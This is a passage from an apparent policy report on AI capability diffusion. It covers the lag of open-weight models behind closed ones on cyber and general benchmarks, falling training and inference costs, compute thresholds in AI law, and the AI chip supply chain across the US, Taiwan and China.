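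Epoch later found longer lags on narrower tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cyber version of the index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

### Why the results disagree

The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's rose slightly. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

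Much of the disagreement comes from the tests, because the same open model gets different lags on different ones:

| Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
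| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months | CAISI, in Lbath and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The scoring rules of a single test can change whether open or closed models appear to lead. When *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) replaced the scoring rules of a security benchmark, the open models' median score went from above the closed models' to below it on two of the stages. On the first of these, the open models' median stayed at 0.63 while the closed models' rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Results can also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a model is allowed. Lyptus Research found that one closed model could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

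Public tests probably make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model to questions that anyone can download, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.8 at 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on the private test it was well below the older Opus 4.6. The science questions may also have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, which would explain part of the contrast.

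AISI and Epoch also average the lag differently. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's figure for 2026 averages over every day, including the days between open releases. If each leading open model is four months behind on release and a new one appears every three months, the lag grows from four months to seven before dropping back, and its daily average is 5.5 months. Both figures are correct, but comparing one organisation's release-day figure with another's daily average would suggest a change that never happened. Epoch also changed its own method between October 2025 and May 2026, and its new average of four months is well inside the old interval, so the new figure is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

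AISI's evidence that the lag has shrunk is better because it comes from one organisation's tests, but the 2026 figure is based on two open models.

### Which date starts the clock

A release date is partly a business decision. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds almost four months to the lag, about as long as the whole lag in some estimates. Open developers also choose their dates. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

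Training dates would better show who can build what, but developers rarely publish them, and it is not always clear which training should count. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the refinement that follows the main training stage. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its results on benchmarks of attack development. Z.ai says these skills developed faster than it had expected.

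Closed developers also hold models back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, and laboratories have other models that they never disclose. Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because it can include only models with enough public results. Open-weight models trail the best existing model by longer than they trail the best one on sale, but only the laboratories know how much longer.

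### Points and months

Points don't convert into months at a steady rate, so measuring the gap in points doesn't avoid the problem of dates. Epoch compares the 8-point gap of 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It compared the 7-point gap of 2025 to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart.

The size of a point can also change as Epoch adds results and re-estimates the index. For example, o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October 2025 data but fewer than 3 points apart in the May 2026 data.

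Measuring the lag in months has the opposite weakness, because the lag can stay constant while the gap in ability changes. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Lyptus Research estimates that the doubling time since 2024 has been 5.7 months, the same as its estimate of the lag, so closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If the doubling time were 9.8 months, its estimate for the whole period since 2019, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long. Months are more useful to a government that wants to know when a particular capability will become public, while the ratio is more useful to one that wants to know how far ahead the best-equipped defenders are.

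### Running costs and consumer hardware

The hardware an open model needs limits who can use it, but in AISI's tests the open models cost less to use than the closed ones. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so the true costs may differ.

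These prices are for data-centre hardware, which a cloud company could in principle be told to monitor. It can't monitor a model that someone runs on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards, the chips sold for gaming computers, matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no newer estimate in late November 2026.

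If an open model catches up with a closed one after four to eight months, and a model that runs on a home computer does so after twelve, a government has perhaps four to eight months in which the capability is public but still needs hardware the government could monitor. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different years and tests. The interval could also be longer in practice if small models owe even more of their scores to tuning on public benchmarks.

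### Does the lag give any warning?

Nobody can measure how long open models take to match a closed model until one has done so, and by then the window for containing that model's capabilities has closed. The measured lag can therefore serve as a leading indicator only for later models, and only if the lag is stable enough to project forward.

Estimates of the lag have had one good test, the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. With the older figure of 6 to 10 months, the match would have come between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 came out in August. In Anthropic's comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, it built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts,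 against 14% for Mythos Preview.

The recent lag thus gave a usable forecast, but the year-old one was too slow. This is a single case, though, and whether the forecast was accurate depends on the measure, since Barry puts GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier than CAISI does. Documented real-world use and private tests also suggest that open models match closed ones on benchmarks before they become as useful.

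The lag also depends on whether a handful of companies keep publishing their models' weights. Meta closed the gap with an open model in 2024, but it offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through its own service. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, did the same with Qwen3-Max. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek followed, the measured lag would jump by months, though no fewer companies could build such models. Any one of those companies could undo the increase with a single release, so the longer lag would not be a sign of safety.

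The lag is most useful for planning. A government that starts work when a powerful closed model appears should assume that it has about four months before an open-weight model matches it. That is enough time for an emergency directive but not for a new statute, which would have to be in place before the closed model exists. Confirmation that an open model has caught up comes too late to help. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out. The developer's announcement comes earlier, but for GLM-5.3 it gave only two weeks' notice. The trend in the lag would be a more valuable signal, because a lag heading towards zero would mean the end of head starts for defenders, but current estimates are too inconsistent to show a trend.

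A window may be too short to use even if it is forecast correctly. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived. Fixing vulnerabilities took longer than finding them. According to Lbath and colleagues, by early November outside maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 reports that Anthropic sent them after a security firm had reviewed them, and 5% of the 3,216 that it sent directly. Attackers had not clearly benefited by then. The typical time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first recorded attack on it has stayed at two to five days since 2022, but those records end in mid-July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3 came out.

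## What it costs to reach a fixed level of AI capability

If developers stopped publishing weights, people who now download models would have to pay to train their own. The expense would stop most of them for a while, and how long would depend on how quickly the cost fell.

"Compute cost" can mean the hourly rent for a chip, the price of one arithmetic operation, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, or the cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score. These can move in opposite directions, as some did in 2026.

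Training cost depends on rents, chip speed and the amount of computation:

training cost = operations needed × (rent per chip-hour ÷ operations per chip-hour)

The part in brackets is the price of one operation. An official who sees rents rising can't conclude that training is becoming more expensive, because faster chips and better methods may outweigh the rise.

### Chip rents

The best-documented rental prices are for the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Contract prices fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price under a one-year contract then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand H100s, which are rented without a contract, had sold out by February 2026.

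SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index of H100 rents, which combines contract and market prices and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. It barely moved, staying between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Someone who compared completed rentals in one month with advertised prices in the next would see a 29% rise even if neither had changed.

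Rents also depend on the age of the chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised rent for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the rent for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise may come from expensive new models being added to the list. Small developers who could use the oldest chips therefore faced falling rents during what the industry called a shortage.

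The latest evidence is mixed. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says the rent for Nvidia's newer B200 chip in early December was $8.92 on one index, up 40% in three months, and $6.62 on another, up 20%. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

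High chip rents may keep some small developers out for now, but they are a poor reason to expect a governance window to stay open. Rents follow demand and can drop as quickly as they rose, so a slump in the AI business would make the same chips cheap again.

### The price of one operation

A chip's speed is fixed, so the price of each operation rises and falls with the chip's rent. On a new one-year H100 contract, an operation cost almost 40% more in March 2026 than in October 2025. Over longer periods, the price falls because faster chips replace slower ones. If a new chip rents for twice as much per hour but performs four times as many operations, each operation costs half as much.

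*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares a Google device from 2019, which performed up to 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, with an H100 in 2024, which performed up to 1,979 trillion for $3.44. The number of operations per dollar grew about elevenfold in five years, or by a factor of 1.6 a year. Training runs don't reach these peak speeds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) uses a slower rate of 30% a year, which would give less than a fourfold gain over the same period.

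Hardware and software gains are easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. The company could call the rewrite a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but it only restored the earlier efficiency, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would overstate progress.

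### Running a model at a fixed score

In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) found that token prices fell during the year while many chip rental prices rose. Between October and November, the average price users paid per token fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). However, this average also falls when users switch to weaker models, so it does not show how much cheaper a given level of capability has become.

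Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this more directly by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Prices per token can mislead because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, may be cheap per token but use many more tokens. The paper multiplies the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, with prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It then fits an equation to the results:

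log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

The regression uses a transformed score to account for the score's limits of 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how quickly the price changes at a fixed score. For frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Including the other models roughly halves that rate.

Some of that fall came from competition, as companies accepted lower profits. To isolate the part due to technical progress, *The Price of Progress* looks only at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The paper also adjusts for cheaper hardware, which leaves a technical gain of about threefold a year.

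How fast prices fell depended heavily on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. On a programming test with only 21 price points, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no fall at all.

Meanwhile, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some runs of the programming test cost thousands of dollars. An attacker who needs only last year's capability can get it for a fraction of last year's price, so a licence for the most expensive uses would affect only people who need the best available model and still pay as much as before.

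### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

For training, the equivalent measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. The name is slightly misleading because most estimates also include gains from better training data.

The often-quoted figure that language models become three times more efficient each year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, and stops before reasoning models appeared.

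The simplest way to update this estimate is to pick a capability level, such as a score of 40 on a general index, and plot the training compute of the first model to reach it and of each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these points over time is the annual gain in compute efficiency. Researchers can repeat this at many capability levels and average the slopes.

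For models from 2023 to 2025, this method gives a roughly 16- to 60-fold fall per year in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The lower figure is the median across capability levels and the higher is a weighted average. Alibaba's open models Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are an example. The second came out about 7.5 months after the first and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to about a 40-fold fall per year. But it used many more tokens per answer, which made it more expensive to run and offset some of the saving in training.

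These rates describe followers catching up. A follower can train on data that stronger models produced, and knows that the goal is achievable. A company at the frontier has neither advantage, so its methods probably improve more slowly. The followers' rate is the relevant one for a government worried about diffusion.

But the slopes of these lines are unreliable. At individual capability levels, they ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the highest clearly can't be real. Errors also tend to make the lines too steep. If a model's compute is underestimated, the model can set a false record and steepen the line, whereas a model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the calculation. Developers also tune later models more closely to the benchmarks.

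Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a statistical model. They first combine 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and then relate it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, the researchers compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. They then calculate *b* for frontier models and measure how much it rises each year, Δ*b*. Efficiency grows each year by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*), which is about 6 when *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297.

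This method avoids the worst outliers, but the answer depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series:

| Models used to find *k* | *k* | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

A low *k* means compute contributes little, so the equation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Their full range of estimates is 1 to 50 times a year.

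Another weakness is that some statistical estimates assume efficiency depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could distort the estimates, perhaps making progress look as much as nine times faster than it is.

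In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day. The case for rapid progress is that several methods with different flaws are all consistent with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored far better on a general knowledge test, and comparing the two directly also gives a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

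### What the estimates mean for a large training run

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, all of it rent, and rents rise by 35% over the next year. Reaching the same capability then costs $100 million × 1.35, divided by the gain in efficiency:

| Gain in efficiency | Basis | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's interval | $67.5 million |
| 3 times | The 2024 estimate, rounded | $45 million |
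| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | $22.5 million |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | $13.5 million |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's interval | $2.7 million |

Even a steep rise in rents doesn't cancel any of these gains. At a gain of 3 times a year, rents would have to triple in a year to keep the cost at $100 million. After one year the estimates still differ by a factor of 25, so we can't tell from them whether a few dozen companies or a great many will then be able to afford the capability. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the new methods.

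### Small developers gain less

These estimates assume that better methods help everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. Their oldest design was the LSTM, a type of network that processes text one step at a time. Their newest was a modern version of the Transformer, the design that began replacing the LSTM in 2017 and is used in today's language models.

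The researchers first changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the older version needed for the same result. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together would give a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM when tested.

That figure applies to the performance a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. At a more demanding level, the advantage grew to 29 times. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, and some commentary still uses those numbers. In both versions, the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute a developer has.

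Converting the totals into annual rates shows the difference in pace:

| Training compute | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | About 20 times | 1.3 times |
| 10^18 FLOP | About 155 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 3,360 times | 2.1 times |

The middle row is an interpolation from Gundlach, and the last is an extrapolation to the typical budget of notable models in 2023. In the last row, the move to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data.

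When an algorithm saves proportionally more compute at larger scales, headline figures for algorithmic progress can partly reflect growth in training runs. Suppose the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten on a small training run and a factor of a thousand on a large one. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then did nothing except buy chips for larger runs would appear to have made its algorithms a hundred times better. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that one sequence of growing models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

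Algorithms have therefore improved slowly for a small developer with a fixed budget. Their efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.3 a year, so a 35% rise in the price of renting hardware would cancel a year's gain. Cheaper hardware may have helped such developers more than better algorithms did over the past decade.

The biggest weakness in this argument is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the last row of the table extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the measured trend becomes a large one over that range. The experiments also don't measure gains from better data or from anything done after pre-training.

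Evidence from hobbyists supports the slower rates, at least for small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, and they publish every record. Gundlach used these records and an older baseline to estimate that efficiency at this scale rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. The contest keeps the data fixed, and a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2 a year.

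Even a slow fall in cost can add up. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests one plausible breakdown of this 600-fold fall: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better and 8 from better data. Overall, the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after about five years, compared with two years if the cost fell by a factor of 10 a year.

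Dependence on scale also makes the next breakthrough harder to predict. A method that greatly improves a large training run may look unremarkable in a small one, or even worse than the method it replaces. A government laboratory that tested new methods on small models could therefore miss the ones that make its rules obsolete. Publication of a promising result would also be weak evidence of whether the method will matter at scale.

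Compute controls may be more durable than their critics expect. Barnett worries that better algorithms will undermine any limit on compute. But if the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, a limit on those runs would also slow the discovery and use of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes this point about energy shortages and chip supplies as well as regulation. I find the argument plausible for new architectures but weaker for data, because, according to Ho, models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

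### Better data and distillation

There are too few new algorithms to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should have been about a million times more efficient. Their designs are not different enough to make this believable. Ho therefore thinks scale accounts for part of the measured gain and better data for much of the rest.

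Developers used to train models on barely filtered web text. They now select the text carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Byrnes considers the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert data good evidence that the data improves their best models, but has no estimate of how much compute it saves.

Published comparisons of web datasets show smaller differences. Most older datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Gundlach thinks that how developers use data matters at least as much as its quality. OpenAI repeated the same text many times when training GPT-2, and could have saved a lot of compute by gathering more text of the same kind. Training on data that closely resembles a test can also raise a model's score without making it equally good at other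 things, so data probably appears to contribute more on specialised benchmarks.

Distillation can save far more compute than any single change of algorithm did in the small-scale experiments. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, but training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the original, a 33-fold saving.

Byrnes proposes that distillation is also the main reason running costs fall. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, and a small model eventually reaches a score that used to require a large one. This would fit the evidence in another paper. *The Price of Progress* finds that prices fall fastest at high scores and suggests that distillation may be a reason.

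Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it speeds up followers much more than leaders. Because followers need access to a stronger model, governments and companies have some influence over how fast they catch up. If much of the catch-up at 16 to 60 times a year comes from copying, a developer might slow its followers considerably by withholding its best model, or by detecting and blocking customers who collect its answers in bulk. This influence lasts only while the strongest models available to copy are closed.

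Access to a stronger model's answers or weights can suddenly cut the cost of matching a capability. A smooth curve fitted to past data hides such drops, so a government that wants early warning should track access to the strongest models as well as the trend in efficiency.

### How a compute threshold ages

Several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A California law of 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

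The trouble is that the number in the law stays the same while the capability behind it moves. Suppose legislators choose 10^25 FLOP because a model with some dangerous skill currently needs that much. To keep covering the same skill, they would have to lower the threshold as follows:

| Gain in efficiency per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
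| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

This table doesn't include chip rental prices. Higher prices may delay a poor developer, but they don't keep a model above a legal threshold that counts operations. The price of a chip-hour is therefore the wrong signal for deciding when such a law needs revision, though it is the easiest of the four costs to look up.

A law aimed at the most advanced models has the opposite problem. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about 17-fold every two years. A fixed threshold would therefore subject more and more ordinary models to the scrutiny that legislators intended for a few exceptional ones. They would have to raise the threshold to keep the law focused on the frontier.

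Toner distinguishes policies for the frontier from policies for a fixed capability, and legislators can't serve both with one threshold. Raising the threshold to follow the frontier lets an older dangerous capability spread without oversight. Lowering it to keep covering that capability brings in universities and small companies whose models may be harmless.

Even for frontier models, compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' index by about as much as the frontier usually advances in a year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch did not expect GPT-6 to repeat the pattern, so it may have been a temporary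 effect of a change in methods.

Distillation creates a similar gap. If the DistilBERT ratio held for modern models, a student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, and would keep nearly all of the teacher's performance. Whether the law covered the student would depend on whether regulators also counted the teacher's compute. Training-compute thresholds are even less able to capture longer reasoning, because it happens after training. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models brought the same benefit as ten times more pre-training compute, but the models cost more to run.

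The estimates are too uncertain for a legislature to account for the decline by lowering the threshold by a fixed percentage each year. After two years, the correct adjustment might be a factor of 4 or 2,500, and a mistake in either direction would leave the law covering the wrong models.

Regulators might instead watch for a change of pace and revise the threshold when they see one. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their capability index would detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling in speed within two to three months, which would be early enough for an agency that can change a threshold on its own. But when the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. On real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just short of the factor of two required to count as a detection.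 An agency could treat a detected acceleration as a reason to look more closely, but hardly as a trigger for new restrictions.

It is more dependable to use the compute threshold as a first filter and test the models near it. If models just below the threshold begin to pass a test for the skill that worries regulators, the threshold is too high, regardless of published efficiency estimates. Such a test can't warn regulators before the first capable model falls below the threshold, but it can limit how many follow. The timing of reviews also matters a great deal. California's law calls for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, and if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, each review will come after a tenfold drop.

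## Who makes AI chips and where they end up

A limit on training compute works only if a government can find the AI chips. They are easiest to find during production, which depends on a handful of companies.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, have other companies manufacture them, but US export rules still govern who may buy them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. (A chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two.) Buyers therefore have an alternative to Nvidia, but it also comes from an American company, so the export control is as strong as before.

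A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A country that can't buy them has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Export controls on these machines have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips, because a country loses years of production for each machine it can't buy.

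TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic wafers, which do the arithmetic. The four American designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. Governments can require a manufacturer to check whose designs it is producing, but these checks can fail. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

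The logic needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then packages the memory and logic together on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Finally, the owner installs the chips in a data centre. A government can inspect the building or require the operator to report who its customers are.

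| Step | Who dominates it | What would count as diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Four US companies | Leading AI developers choose chips designed elsewhere |
| Lithography | ASML | A second company sells EUV machines, or older machines make dense chips cheaply |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Another country's factories produce a rising share of advanced wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Chinese output rises, or chips work well with ordinary memory |
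| Packaging | TSMC | Other factories can reliably join large chips and memory |
| Data centres | Five US companies | More chips go to small sites or to owners no government can easily inspect |

Controlling a step in chip production gives a government the most leverage when that step is also the scarcest. Epoch AI found that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, but that memory became the main shortage during 2025. A government that controls only one step may therefore control one that its target can easily do without.

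Buyers can also stock up before a control takes effect. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month the United States restricted such sales. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips, and should run out in 2026. The control therefore took more than a year to have its full effect. During that time, Huawei's output was a better measure of its stored memory than of how much memory China could make.

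### What China can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends on SMIC to manufacture its logic dies and increasingly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, for memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its 2026 output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

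Only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory made in China, so most of them are not evidence that China can make such memory in quantity. Of the rest, about 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign memory, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The exact mix is uncertain.

China has more room to expand in logic. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and expected SMIC to stop limiting Huawei's output. But wafer counts overstate chip supply. SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a finished Huawei processor takes about eight months, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC. Huawei also shares SMIC's capacity with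 other customers, including the Chinese designer Cambricon, whose target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026 would, according to Tom's Hardware, require SMIC to shift capacity between important customers.

The available evidence on lithography is a forecast from Epoch AI, which expects that China will probably not produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. That would keep SMIC at roughly half of TSMC's transistor density. If a Chinese machine went into regular production earlier, most of the estimates for this part of the supply chain would be too low.

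Memory is changing fastest. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch, expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. To see what this does to Nvidia's lead, one can split the lead into two factors:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = (ratio of usable memory) × (ratio of computing power per gigabyte of memory)

If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch's median estimates give:

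| Year | Usable memory | Computing power per gigabyte | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Nvidia's overall lead halves, but its lead in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of what it was. An official who tracked only total output would see a comfortable lead in 2028 and might miss that memory had become a much weaker chokepoint. The remaining lead would then come from faster American designs and denser circuits, which depend on lithography.

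The number of wafers that CXMT starts each month is a leading indicator, since Epoch assumes a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Orders for memory-making equipment would give longer notice.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Epoch is still adding sites, so the other 56% is not necessarily hidden. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Four other American sites each have between 770,000 and a little over a million H100-equivalents.

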